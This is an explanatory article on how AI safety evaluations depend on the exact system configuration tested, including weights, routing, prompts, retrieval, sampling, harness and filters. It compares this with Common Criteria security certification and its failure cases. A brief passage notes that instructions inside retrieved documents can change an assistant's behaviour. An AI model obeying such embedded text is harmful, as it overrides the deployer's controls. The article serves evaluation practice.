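# Which AI System Configuration a Safety Evaluation Covers

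## The parts of an AI system that a safety evaluation may or may not cover

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system can do harm, whether it tends to, and whether its protections hold. AI companies run these evaluations, usually before a release, and so do outside testers and government institutes. People then tend to report the result by model name, saying, for example, that a particular model "passed".

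A safety evaluation tests a specific *configuration* of an AI system, the full set of components and settings that can affect its behaviour. These include the model's learned numbers, the instructions placed before the user's words, the tools and the filters. The glossary of OpenAI's recommendations, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), defines a configuration as the "Exact tested system and evaluation conditions, beyond the model name." Many configurations can share one name, and a result from one may not hold for another. An evaluation report therefore needs a *configuration statement* that specifies exactly which configuration the testers ran, what they left out and what they assumed.

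### One request, layer by layer

Later sections will return to this hypothetical example. A medical clinic puts an appointment assistant on its website. The assistant's model is hosted, meaning that it runs on the provider's computers, and the clinic's software sends it requests and receives replies through an interface called an API. Before launch, a tester plays ordinary patients in 300 conversations and finds no harmful actions, defined as changing or revealing another patient's booking, messaging the wrong person, or giving advice on treatment.

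Suppose a patient asks the assistant to move Thursday's blood test to next week, and also asks whether to fast beforehand. The clinic's software sends this message in a request that includes a model name. The name may be a *snapshot*, a dated version that the provider promises to leave unchanged, or an *alias*, which the provider may point at newer versions. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, typically moved its aliases within a week of a new release and advised customers to use dated versions in live products. The clinic uses a dated snapshot, but this fixes only part of the system. Anthropic, for instance, promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the underlying model behind an ID stays constant, and much of what is described below lies outside that model.

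The request next reaches the provider's *serving stack*, which is the hardware, inference software, numerical precision and routing used to run the model. Routing decides which model answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it included a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, smaller versions took over once a user reached a usage limit, and the company kept training the router on live signals such as users switching models. A month later, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing safety routing, which could send a single message in a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model.

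Routing can also depend on how the user reaches the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that automated classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. When they block a request, the Claude apps by default run it again on a less capable Opus model and label the answer to show the switch. On the API, a blocked request returns a stop reason instead of an answer unless the customer has configured the switch. If a tester on the API and a member of the public in the app sent the same blocked request to "Fable 5", the tester could get no answer while the app user got one from a different model.

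The clinic's request contains the patient's words and a *system prompt*, instructions that the developer or deployer places before the user's input. The clinic's prompt limits the assistant to bookings and the clinic's own documents, requires a date-of-birth check before any change to the calendar, and sends other medical questions to a nurse. The software also searches a *retrieval source*, a document store or search service, and inserts what it finds into the model's input, a technique usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For the question about fasting, it retrieves the clinic's preparation sheet for blood tests. The prompt, sheet and question all reach the model as text, and any of them can contain instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns developers that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files, and strongly recommends auditing the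 files the model can access. A receptionist who rewrites the preparation sheet may therefore change how the assistant behaves without changing any code.

The model then uses its *weights*, the learned numbers that make it up, to compute a raw score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. *Sampling settings* control how the software picks one token based on these scores. At temperature *T*, a token with raw score *z* gets a probability proportional to *e*^(*z*/*T*), so a low temperature favours tokens that already had high scores. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, as many as it takes for their probabilities to reach *p*.

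The clinic has set temperature to 0.5 and top-p to 0.95. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives a 90% probability to a token that begins the date-of-birth check and 10% to one that skips it. At temperature 0.5, the 10% falls to about 1.2%. The likelier token's probability now exceeds 0.95, so top-p removes the other token. The clinic's tester would never see the model skip the check at this point, however many conversations the test included. Another customer running the same weights at temperature 1 would see the model skip it about one time in ten.

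Some current models no longer offer these controls. OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from GPT-6 requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none", and its most capable GPT-6 model does not support "none". When these controls are unavailable, the setting to record is reasoning effort, which governs how much the model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI lets an application change this setting during a conversation. The clinic's snapshot still accepts temperature and top-p.

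To use a tool, a model produces structured text with the tool's name and the details to fill in. The clinic's software then runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model as further input. The assistant has three tools: read calendar, write calendar and send message. Moving one blood test uses all three, with a new pass through the model after each. The software that runs this loop is the *harness*, which supplies prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. The harness can determine whether a behaviour appears at all. OpenAI gives the example of a model that may finish a long task in a harness that tracks progress and retries failed actions, but never completes it in a simpler one. Retries can also cause errors that don't come from the model's weights. If the clinic's harness repeats a calendar write that had already gone through, the patient ends up with two appointments.

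The last part is the *safeguards*, which are the filters, monitors and blocking systems around the model. The clinic's output filter scans text before it reaches a patient and blocks treatment advice and other patients' details. It does not check calendar entries, so it would not catch a wrong booking. The provider may also run its own safeguards before or after the model processes a request. The clinic does not control these or see them in detail.

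### Model and system

Most of these layers belong to the AI *system* rather than the AI *model*, though people use both terms loosely. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", many of which don't clearly separate a model from a system. For present-day neural networks, they propose that a model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to compute with them, and that a system consists of one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects these and any other components.

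By that test, the clinic's weights are part of the model, but the system prompt, document store and temperature are not. The output filter is harder to classify because some filters are hand-written rules and others are trained. Sun and colleagues count trained parts as one model when the parts work together on a single inference and cannot do that job separately, so a trained filter that runs on its own is probably best seen as a second model inside the same system.

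European law makes a similar distinction. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but not a system on its own. It needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. The European Commission takes this to mean that an AI agent will usually be a system, since it typically contains a general-purpose model and has some form of interface. The clinic's assistant would also be a system.

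The distinction between a model and the system built around it can determine who is held responsible for harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. The court attributed the fault to the system's developers rather than to the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the behaviour.

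A good test result for one component does not show that the whole system is safe. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of parking. Testing the object-recognition model does not establish that the car is safe, because the car also has to manoeuvre and avoid obstacles. The same fault can also take different forms in different systems, as Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) shows with fabrication. A general-purpose model may invent a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy. An agent with tools can go further and process the wrong refund.

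Anthropic's current products show that a model name can be a poor description of what a safety result covers. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November versions. In the company's cyberattack tests, which involved no attempts to evade the safeguards, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. The company wrote that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. The cyberattack tests also ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocks flagged requests, whereas the apps pass them to another model by default.

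Anthropic assessed Mythos 5's alignment, meaning roughly whether a model acts as its developers intend, and inferred that Fable 5's would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable for tendencies that come from the weights, but it provides no evidence about whether Fable 5's classifiers work.

The classifiers can also change while the name stays the same. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related switches to a less capable model in Anthropic's testing. The company expected the change to help with, among other things, everyday health questions such as how to interpret a lab result. If the clinic had built its assistant on Fable 5 and turned switching on, some patients' questions would have gone to the less capable model in July but to Fable 5 in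 September.

### What a safety evaluation asks

Which layers a tester should switch on depends on what the tester wants to find out. Safety evaluations ask three kinds of question.

Some safety evaluations test what a system *can* do if someone tries hard to make it. Testers use *elicitation*, which means adjusting prompts, tools and budgets to draw the capability out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* places tests of maximal capability at the point where a model is most powerful, typically after its training to follow instructions and before developers add safety guardrails. Refusals and blocked replies interfere with these tests because they hide what the model could have done.

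A safety evaluation may also cover what the system *tends* to do, often called its propensity. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, gives the example of a system that can write malicious code but does so only when specifically asked. A test of coding skill would not show that the system waits to be asked, and a record of harmless behaviour would not show that it can write such code. To measure propensity, testers want conditions close to ordinary use. Singapore AISI recommends accessing the system the way its users do, with the relevant tools, filters and stored history in place.

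Testing whether the safeguards hold against someone trying to get past them requires an attacker. OpenAI's playbook calls for the strongest credible attack within a defined budget, and for a report that describes the safeguard configuration tested.

The playbook's list of claims differs slightly from this one. It includes capability, safeguards and comparisons between models, but a footnote excludes propensity because more work is needed on how the choice of harness affects propensity tests. This is a problem for the clinic, whose 300 conversations mostly address propensity because nobody tried to draw out the worst the assistant could do or attacked the filter. Because the filter was on, the count of zero also doesn't show whether the model never produced a harmful message or produced several that the filter stopped. The filter's logs would settle this, if the tester kept them.

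### What "the model passed" leaves out

Here is what the clinic's tester actually ran, and who is in a position to alter each part after the test.

| Part | In the clinic's test | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One dated snapshot | The developer, by naming another; the provider, by retiring it |
| Serving stack and routing | Whatever the provider was running at the time | The provider |
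| System prompt | Bookings and clinic documents only, date-of-birth check, other medical questions to a nurse | The developer |
| Retrieval source | The clinic's document store as it stood that week | Any member of staff who edits a document |
| Tools and harness | Read calendar, write calendar, send message; retries after a failed call | The developer or the calendar's supplier |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.5, top-p 0.95 | The developer |
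| Output filter | On, for text to patients only | The developer |
| Provider's safeguards | On, details unknown to the clinic | The provider |

The statement "The model passed" identifies at most the first row, and it doesn't identify even that if "the model" means an alias. It also omits the number of conversations, the definition of harm, and the fact that every tester behaved like a cooperative patient. A second clinic could use the same snapshot, add a tool that reads medical records, leave out the filter, and quote the same statement without realizing that it describes a different system.

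Makers of firewalls, smart cards and operating systems have long dealt with the same problem under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. A Common Criteria certificate applies to a particular version of a product in a particular configuration, and the evaluation starts from a written description of the parts being evaluated, which are called the *target of evaluation*. The scheme is a useful precedent for both its method and its failures, since customers often run certified products in modes that the certificate does not cover.

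## How Common Criteria defines the product under evaluation

To get a Common Criteria certificate, a vendor writes down what it wants evaluated, an accredited laboratory tests the product against that document, and a national certification scheme reviews the laboratory's work. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a survey of how these evaluations fail, reports that they take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. More than thirty countries recognise the certificates, and products for US national security systems need one. The rules are in the standard, Common Criteria (2022), and in a companion manual for laboratories, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (Common Criteria, 2022).

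### Drawing the boundary

The vendor decides what to include in the target of evaluation, which can be a whole product, several products together or a small part of one. For instance, a vendor may certify only the cryptographic co-processor of a smart-card chip, or the whole chip except for that co-processor. The standard allows both, as long as nobody presents the evaluation of a part as an evaluation of the whole product.

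Everything outside the boundary belongs to the *operational environment*, which the laboratory does not evaluate. This includes the rest of the product, the computer it runs on, the network, the building and the staff.

A certificate has to specify which settings it covers as well as which components. An operating system's options can be combined in a huge number of ways, some of which would break the security requirements. The vendor therefore writes separate instructions for the certified version, which permit either a single configuration or a set of configurations that do not differ in ways relevant to security. Every permitted configuration must meet the requirements, so a vendor that leaves an option open must be able to show that the product meets them with that option on and with it off.

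### The security target

The vendor records the boundary and its claims about the product in the *security target*. The vendor and laboratory use this document to agree on what to test before the evaluation, and buyers use it afterwards to see what the laboratory tested.

The security target opens with version identifiers for the document and the product, followed by an overview of a few paragraphs and a description of several pages. The description lists the hardware, software and manuals that make up the target of evaluation, gives each separately delivered part a unique identifier, and states which configurations the evaluation covers. The laboratory checks that a reader could not mistake an excluded part for an included one, and that the product's name and type do not mislead. One of the standard's examples of a misleading type is a "firewall" that is secure only if everyone who can connect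 through it is benign.

The security problem comes next. It consists of threats, the organisation's own security policies, and assumptions about the operational environment. A threat consists of someone or something that could do harm, an asset, and a harmful action, such as a paid hacker copying confidential files from a company's network. An assumption might be that users will not write down their passwords. The laboratory takes assumptions as true, and under the standard "they are not tested in any way." But the vendor may make assumptions only about the environment, not about the target's own behaviour.

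The vendor then divides the solution into objectives for the target and objectives for the environment, and translates the target's objectives into functional requirements written in a standardised language. A tracing links the threats, objectives and requirements. For example, if the threat is that someone reads confidential data travelling from A to B, there must be an objective to address it, such as keeping the data confidential in transit, and at least one requirement that achieves that objective. Any objective that doesn't address a threat, policy or assumption must be removed. The vendor can then argue that the target and environment together counter the threats, provided the target meets its requirements and the environment meets its objectives.

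The weak point of this argument is that the vendor can move so much into the environment. When a supplier will not hand over the source code or test evidence for a component, the vendor places that component outside the boundary and adds an objective that it works as intended, but nobody checks whether it does. Patel gives the example of a product that leaves authentication to a company's own user directory. Each such move may be reasonable, but enough of them leave the laboratory little to evaluate.

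### A worked example

The standard illustrates the opening of a security target with an invented multi-user database from a company called MauveCorp. The security target's reference is "MauveRAM Database ST, version 1.3, MauveCorp Specification Team, 11 October 2017", and the database's is "MauveCorp MauveRAM Database v5.12". The two need separate identifiers because one product can go through several evaluations, each with its own security target. According to the overview, the database serves up to 1,024 users at once, accepts passwords with tokens or biometric logins, and can undo ten thousand transactions.

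The standard does not carry MauveRAM any further, but sample entries elsewhere in it can complete the picture:

- Included: the database application and the manuals for running it securely.
- Excluded: the remote client software that normally comes with such a database.
- Required but not evaluated: a 64-bit server with at least 16 GB of memory and a named version of an operating system.
- Assumed: no connection to an untrusted network, no other application on the same machine, administrator consoles in a restricted area, and trained users.

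Suppose a company buys version 5.12, installs it on a server that also runs a website, and lets staff log in from home through the client software. It owns the certified product, but it has broken two of the assumptions, and its staff use the database through a program that the laboratory never examined. A reader could learn this in a few minutes from the security target, but not from theusual short claim that "MauveRAM is certified".

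Assumptions in real evaluations can be just as demanding. Microsoft obtained certificates for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 under a set of requirements that includes an assumption labelled A.PEER. Under this assumption, every other system the product communicates with is under the same management and follows the same security policy, which is not true of a computer that exchanges email with strangers.

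### Protection profiles, exact conformance and assurance levels

A vendor that writes its own security target can choose claims that are easy to meet. To prevent this, buyers and technical groups write *protection profiles*, which set out the threats, assumptions and requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls, rather than for a particular implementation. A vendor then bases its security target on the profile.

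The profile also specifies how closely the vendor must follow it. Under demonstrable conformance, the vendor may solve the profile's security problem in a different way if the result is at least as restrictive. Under strict conformance, the security target must contain everything in the profile and may add more. Exact conformance requires everything in the profile and forbids additions, although the profile itself can include optional requirements and choices. For example, a profile might let vendors generate encryption keys by any of three families of methods, including RSA with keys of at least 2,048 bits. The security target must state the choice, and the laboratory tests the product against it.

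The United States scheme requires exact conformance, which forbids a vendor from claiming more than the profile's minimum requirements. The 2022 edition added this rule to the standard. The rule lets a profile's writers control what its name stands for, so that two certified products in the same category have met the same requirements. But evaluators do not assess a security feature that the profile omits, even if customers rely on it heavily.

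Even under the looser kinds of conformance, profiles also prevent a vendor from adding an assumption that removes a threat the product is supposed to handle. The Common Criteria methodology gives the example of a firewall vendor that assumes its product will connect only to trusted devices. The laboratory must reject that assumption because a firewall's purpose is to filter untrusted traffic.

The older approach, still common outside the United States, grades how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) defines seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 ("functionally tested") to EAL7 ("formally verified design and tested"). At EAL1 the laboratory tests the product against a specification, reads the manuals and searches public sources for possible vulnerabilities, none of which requires the vendor's help. From EAL4 up, it also examines the implementation,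 such as the source code. Higher levels also require mathematical descriptions of the design and resistance to more capable attackers.

Evaluation assurance levels (EALs) measure how thoroughly the evaluated part of a product was examined, not how much of the product was evaluated. An EAL7 certificate for a co-processor is therefore no evidence about the rest of the chip. Similarly, a report that experts spent several hundred hours attacking an AI system can sound like broad coverage even if they tested only one configuration.

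A security target has to name the edition of the standard it follows, because several are in circulation. According to *CC 2022 Transition* (2023), a summary by the testing laboratory atsec, new exact-conformance evaluations may use the edition before CC 2022 until 31 December 2026. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is a newer edition of the standard's first part.

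### Tying the document to the tested product

Two groups of configuration management requirements help ensure that the laboratory tests the product described. ALC_CMC covers how the vendor identifies and controls each item, and ALC_CMS covers which items must be on the vendor's list.

At the lowest level the product must carry its unique reference. Software might display its name and version at start-up or in reply to a command, and a chip might have a part number stamped on it. The laboratory checks that this label and the labels on the manuals match the security target. At higher levels every item on the list needs its own identifier, and the vendor must control who can change the item. Patel describes vendors whose paperwork gives a version number but does not connect it to the firmware file the laboratory received.

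The vendor's manuals must explain how to turn the delivered product into the evaluated configuration. The requirements for preparation guides, AGD_PRE, cover acceptance and installation. A customer must be able to confirm that every part has arrived in the correct version, detect tampering, install the product, and respond if an installation step fails. The laboratory carries out the whole procedure using only the supplied instructions and treats any difficulty as a possible fault in the guide.

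AGD_OPE covers daily operation. For each kind of user, the guide must list the security settings under that user's control, their secure and insecure values, and the product's modes of operation, including what happens after a failure. It must also describe what people have to do to satisfy the assumptions about the environment. All seven assurance levels include the same requirements for both guides, so even at the lowest level, customers must receive instructions for setting up the configuration that the laboratory tested.

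Once the product is in that configuration, the laboratory tests the claims. A typical claim concerns cipher suites, which are named combinations of algorithms that two computers can agree to use for an encrypted connection. If the security target lists twelve, the evaluator connects to the product, offers one suite at a time and records which ones it accepts. In Patel's illustration, the product accepts only nine, so the vendor has to amend the claim or fix the product. Other tests check that the product refuses what it should. For example, the evaluator might build a deliberately broken security certificate and confirm that the product rejects it for the right reason.

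The laboratory writes up its evidence in a technical report for the national scheme. That report stays confidential, while the security target and a certification report become public.

### The certificate, word by word

Patel sums up a certificate's meaning in one sentence, paraphrased here, and argues that every word of it matters. A certificate means that an accredited laboratory examined this version of the product, in its evaluated configuration, against the requirements in its security target, using the common methodology, and that a national scheme reviewed the work.

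- "This version" means one numbered build. The next release falls outside the certificate even if it only fixes a security flaw, unless the vendor uses a procedure called assurance continuity to extend the certificate.
- "Its evaluated configuration" means the settings that the certified version's own instructions produce. An administrator who departs from them has a product to which the certificate does not apply.
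- "The requirements in its security target" limits the result to functions inside the boundary. A product's most popular features may lie outside it.
- "The common methodology" means that the laboratory completed a fixed set of checks to a stated depth. It does not mean that the product has no vulnerabilities.

A national scheme's review checks the laboratory but does not cover the buyer's own circumstances. Under the standard, the buyer should confirm that the security target addresses the right threats, that the environment meets the stated objectives, and that staff followed the guides when they installed and ran the product. The buyer can rely on the certificate's assurance only if all three conditions hold, and so has to supply part of the evidence for it.

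### An equivalent for AI systems

The definition of a target of evaluation does not exclude AI systems. Most of the scheme's elements have a natural counterpart in the clinic's appointment assistant.

| Common Criteria | The clinic's assistant |
|---|---|
| Target of evaluation | System prompt, document store, harness, three tools, sampling settings and output filter; perhaps the model |
| Operational environment | The provider's serving stack and safeguards, the calendar supplier, the clinic's staff |
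| Security target | A configuration statement, together with the harms considered and the claims made |
| Product reference | The model's snapshot name, plus a version number for the prompt, documents, harness and filter |
| Assumption | Only trained staff edit the preparation sheets |
| Functional requirement | No change to the calendar before a date-of-birth check |
| Configuration management | A stored copy of every file in the tested build |
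| Preparation and operation guides | Instructions for setting up the assistant as tested, and for what to do if the filter fails |
| Protection profile | Shared requirements for all medical appointment assistants |
| Assurance level | How much access, time and skill the tester had |

Filling in the table shows a gap in the clinic's test. The tester played only cooperative patients, so the test relied on an unwritten assumption that all patients are benign. Under Common Criteria, a vendor would have to write that assumption down. A profile for public-facing assistants would probably forbid it, for the same reason that a firewall vendor may not assume that traffic is trusted.

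The table is less help in deciding whether the model belongs inside the boundary. If the clinic includes the model, it needs evidence about weights and serving software that the provider may not share. If the clinic leaves the model out, the rule for third-party components applies, and the evaluation assumes that the model works as intended, which is what most people want to find out when they ask whether the assistant is safe.

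Common Criteria has a partial answer, called composite evaluation. In the smart-card industry, one laboratory evaluates a chip and writes a report for the laboratory that later evaluates the software running on it. The report covers the attacks and tests that the first laboratory considered, and it can set conditions, such as a required start-up sequence for the software. The second laboratory checks those conditions and reuses the earlier results. An AI provider could similarly publish an evaluation of its model with conditions for customers, such as keeping a certain filter on. The clinic's evaluator would then need to test only the clinic's own parts and how they interact with the model.

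This technique requires that the upper layer use the lower one without modifying it. A system prompt doesn't modify the model's weights, but it can change almost all of the model's behavior. Patients' messages and preparation sheets also reach the model as text, so a sentence in any of these texts can change how the model treats the rest. The standard describes a similar arrangement, in which components lack separation and can influence each other through unintended channels, but it provides no specific technique for evaluating it.

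Hosted services, like cloud software in general, raise a further problem. The preparation guides exist so that a customer can bring the product into its evaluated configuration. Patel points out that when the vendor runs the only copy and keeps changing it, there is no such configuration for the customer to reach. The clinic can set its own prompt and temperature, but it cannot install a particular build of the provider's serving software.

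### Why a model's behaviour cannot be listed

The most serious difficulty is in writing the requirements. A protection profile works because its claims form a list that the laboratory can check one by one. Patel argues that this method fails for a machine-learning component because the component's behaviour is a learned function. Testers discover its typical failures, such as those caused by inputs crafted to fool it or conditions unlike its training data, but nobody can specify them in advance. It is unclear what a requirement for even a simple classifier should state, or what a standard test of it would be.

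Requirements for ordinary software can be easier to test than those for an AI system, but conventional programs also have far more possible behaviours than anyone can test. Patel acknowledges that laboratories mostly check one requirement at a time and can miss faults that appear only when two features interact. Still, each entry on a list of cipher suites has a clear test, and testers don't have to guess what else might count as a cipher suite. "The assistant does not give advice on treatment" is also a single entry, but a patient can ask for such advice in endless ways, and many answers are borderline.

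Testing a claim of that kind yields a statistical estimate. Zero failures in the clinic's 300 conversations is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. That bound holds only if the 300 were a random sample of the conversations the assistant will have, and patients trying to get around the assistant's rules would not resemble that sample. The certificate's "pass" doesn't include such an estimate, so an AI version would have to state the failure rate, the population of conversations it applies to and how hard attackers tried.

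The standard lets authors define requirements that are missing from its catalogue, but deciding what to require of a learned component is difficult, and Patel considers this question still open. Patel cites a 2025 preprint by Lopez-Flores and Muñoz on the related problem of keeping certification evidence current while a system with learned components continues to change, and describes it as early work on maintenance.

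A developer can reduce the problem by enforcing requirements in ordinary code instead of through the model. If the clinic relies on its system prompt to enforce the date-of-birth check, an evaluator can only sample conversations and count how often the model complies. If the harness instead blocks every calendar change until code has matched the date of birth against the patient's record, the evaluator can read that code and test it with a correct date, a wrong date and no date, much as a laboratory tests a login screen. The requirement then holds whatever the model writes, provided the model has no other way to change the calendar. The ban on treatment advice is harder to move into code, because recognising such advice requires judgement about language, and a filter that can do this is usually another learned model.

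## How certified products end up running outside their certified configuration

A certificate helps a customer only if the product is in its evaluated configuration and stays there. Patel's survey covers the ways products fail to meet this condition, along with failures in the evaluation itself. It draws on Patel's experience testing network and server products at an accredited US laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and on published security targets, certification reports and protection profiles. The survey sorts the failures into nine classes, roughly in the order they arise.

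| Class | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| E1: scoping | The vendor draws the boundary too wide to supply evidence for, draws it too narrow to be useful, or moves security functions into the environment |
| E2: profile conformance | The product lacks something its protection profile demands, such as local storage for audit logs |
| E3: requirement coverage | The product does not behave as its security target states |
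| E4: evidence | Documents do not match the build, or test records do not show why a test passed |
| E5: cryptography | The vendor makes exact claims about libraries and chips that other companies built |
| E6: functional testing | The laboratory tests thoroughly where testing is easy and thinly where it is hard |
| E7: vulnerability analysis | Buyers mistake a limited search for known flaws for a determined attack |
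| E8: guidance | The manuals do not lead customers to the tested state, or customers never read them |
| E9: drift | The product and its settings change after certification |

Scoping, guidance and drift are the classes of failure that most directly leave customers running something other than what a laboratory tested. Client confidentiality kept Patel from describing products seen at the laboratory, but public documents provide examples. Patel does not say how common any class of failure is, and the first-hand evidence comes from one evaluator working under one national scheme.

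### The boundary leaves out what customers use

In June 1995 the US government listed the workstation and server editions of Windows NT 3.5 with a C2 rating under the Orange Book, an American predecessor of Common Criteria. C2 meant, roughly, that the system controlled access user by user, cleared storage before reusing it and kept an audit log. Lee and Schell (1996), in *Network Security*, quote the listing as it stood in July. It described both editions as "standalone workstations" with minimal security differences, because the evaluated configuration had no network environment. Customers bought the server edition to run networks, but the rating covered it only with the network disconnected.

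Lee and Schell were writing for Novell, a competitor, but Microsoft's own documents support their account. Microsoft's *C2 Security Overview* describes the standalone evaluation as complete and the networking evaluation as still in progress. A Microsoft support article, *C2 evaluation and certification for Windows NT*, says the company left some components out to save time and reduce the load on the National Security Agency (NSA), not because they would have failed. *NT scales C2 security heights*, Linux Today's repost of an article from The Register, says administrators also had to disable the floppy drive.

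Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) announced a C2 rating for Windows NT 4.0 in December 1999. According to a SANS Institute paper, this rating covered both networked and standalone machines. In the four and a half years between the previous American rating and this one, anyone who connected an NT machine to a network took it outside the certified configuration.

Later Windows versions earned Common Criteria certificates that did allow a network, but only under the A.PEER assumption that everyone on it was friendly. Some of these certificates were at EAL4, the highest level that commercial products commonly reach. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar et al., 2023) summarises a critique by Shapiro, who argued that the level means little in practice unless one also considers the usage scenario. For Windows, that scenario was a well-managed community of users with no hostile members.

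A more recent example is Hikvision's (2018) security target for two series of network cameras. The cameras are intended for a local network "totally isolated from other networks", including the internet. Customers must also switch off ten services and functions, among them UPnP and dynamic DNS, which people commonly use to reach a camera from outside the network.

SERTIT, Norway's certification authority, certified the cameras at EAL2 with an added requirement for handling reported flaws. Its report (SERTIT, 2018) lists the threat that attackers will intercept and alter video in transit, but also the assumption that attackers cannot connect any malicious device to the camera's network. A protection profile can stop a vendor from assuming away a threat like this, but the vendor did not claim that these cameras conformed to one.

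Janovsky and colleagues cite this certificate as a possible case of a vendor narrowing the scope to avoid scrutiny, and infer that the network interface probably went untested. That inference seems too strong, since SERTIT's report describes laboratory tests of the cameras' encrypted connections and of known weaknesses in their web interface. Those tests are useful to any buyer, but a shop owner who connects the camera to an ordinary office network still breaks the assumption the certificate depends on. In *Hikvision Network Camera Series iDS-2CD7x V5.9.22 Security Target*, Zhu (2026) allows a firewall or gateway to isolate a newer range of cameras, but still assumes that nobody can reach the camera's management interface or video stream from the internet.

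An evaluation sometimes excludes the part of a product that customers buy it for. The IBM 4758 was a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer in which banks keep cryptographic keys. It held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic modules. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) explains that the evaluation covered the hardware and core software but left out IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the software that controls what a user may do with the keys.

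The CCA was meant to prevent any one person from learning a sensitive key. It would export a 112-bit key only if it was encrypted under another 112-bit key. Each 112-bit key consists of two 56-bit halves. The module encrypts with the left half, decrypts with the right half and encrypts again with the left, so a key with two identical halves is no stronger than a single 56-bit key.

An attacker could make the module generate two 56-bit keys and find their values by trying every possibility, which took two days in 2001. Because the CCA did not bind the halves of a key together, the attacker could then join halves with known values into a 112-bit key that looked legitimate, make the module export the bank's other keys encrypted under it, and decrypt them all. The mesh, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors in the casing did not prevent this attack.

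Anderson's textbook chapter *System Evaluation and Assurance* describes the same gap in digital signatures. Smart-card vendors wrote protection profiles for cards that create legally binding signatures, but left out the PC that shows people what they are signing. A certified card will therefore sign whatever a virus on the PC sends it.

### The instructions do not lead to the tested state

Even when the boundary is sensible, customers have to rely on the vendor's manuals to put the product into the evaluated configuration. Patel writes that the evaluator is often the first person to follow those manuals on a real device. Steps may be missing or out of order, or a menu may have been renamed since the vendor wrote the guide. Sometimes only a factory reset can undo a mistake. Evaluators can consult the security target and test plan, but an ordinary administrator has to search online for help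 and has limited time to make changes.

A device may also be configured correctly and then lose that configuration when it restarts. Evaluators test for this by changing a setting, restarting the device and checking whether the setting is still in place, because on real hardware it sometimes is not. If the guide omits the step that saves the setting, an administrator who follows it exactly can lose the evaluated configuration at the first restart without noticing.

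The most common-sense explanation for the gap is that administrators don't read the document that lists the certified settings. Vendors usually put these settings in a separate Common Criteria supplement, because certified mode is more restrictive than most customers want. Administrators work from the main manual, and Patel says they can run a certified product for years without learning that a supplement exists. This part of the survey relies mostly on Patel's general experience of laboratory work and has less support from public records than the material on scoping.

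Public checklists show how much vendors ask of administrators. Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 C2 Compliance Checklist* has them stop the computer from caching logon information, clear the paging file at every shutdown, restrict who can install printer drivers, and limit access to the floppy and CD-ROM drives, among many other steps. Several of these make a machine less convenient to use, and an administrator who had never heard of the checklist would have little reason to do them all.

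Professional developers can miss an instruction too. The Athena IDProtect smart card was certified under both Common Criteria and FIPS 140-2, and its software used a certified cryptographic library from Atmel. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the library's security target described a secure and a fast set of functions for elliptic-curve cryptography, and stated that the fast set had no protection against attackers who measure a chip's power use.

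Researchers later found that the time the card took to sign leaked information about its private key. They think the card probably used the fast functions by mistake. If so, a certified component was running without its protections inside another certified product, and the second evaluation did not catch it. An AI provider and its customers might want to use this kind of composite evaluation, but the conditions attached to the first result help only if the second evaluator checks them.

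### Small changes after installation

Other customers set up the product in its evaluated configuration but later change it. Patel gives the examples of an administrator who enables an extra cipher suite so that an old machine can connect, and one who changes a setting while troubleshooting and never changes it back. Each change is reasonable, and afterwards the product still works and its certificate looks the same. Installing a security patch can also move a product off its certified version, so customers then have to choose between patching and staying certified.

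Security experts described this kind of erosion before Common Criteria existed. Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reports the view that administrators were responsible for restricting access to each machine's power switch, floppy drive and case. Experts told the outlet that real users of C2 systems rarely followed such guidelines. Staff with security clearances who worked in restricted buildings often came to see the extra precautions as unnecessary. This is expert opinion, not survey evidence, but it is plausible that people drop a precaution when other safeguards make it look redundant.

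Users also work around security features that are inconvenient. Anderson describes a UK government email system that made users restart their PCs whenever they moved between compartments, the separate areas for different kinds of information. Users agreed among themselves to put everything in common compartments, which in Anderson's view wasted an investment of at least £100 million. Anderson does not connect the example to certification, but passing an evaluation would not have changed the outcome.

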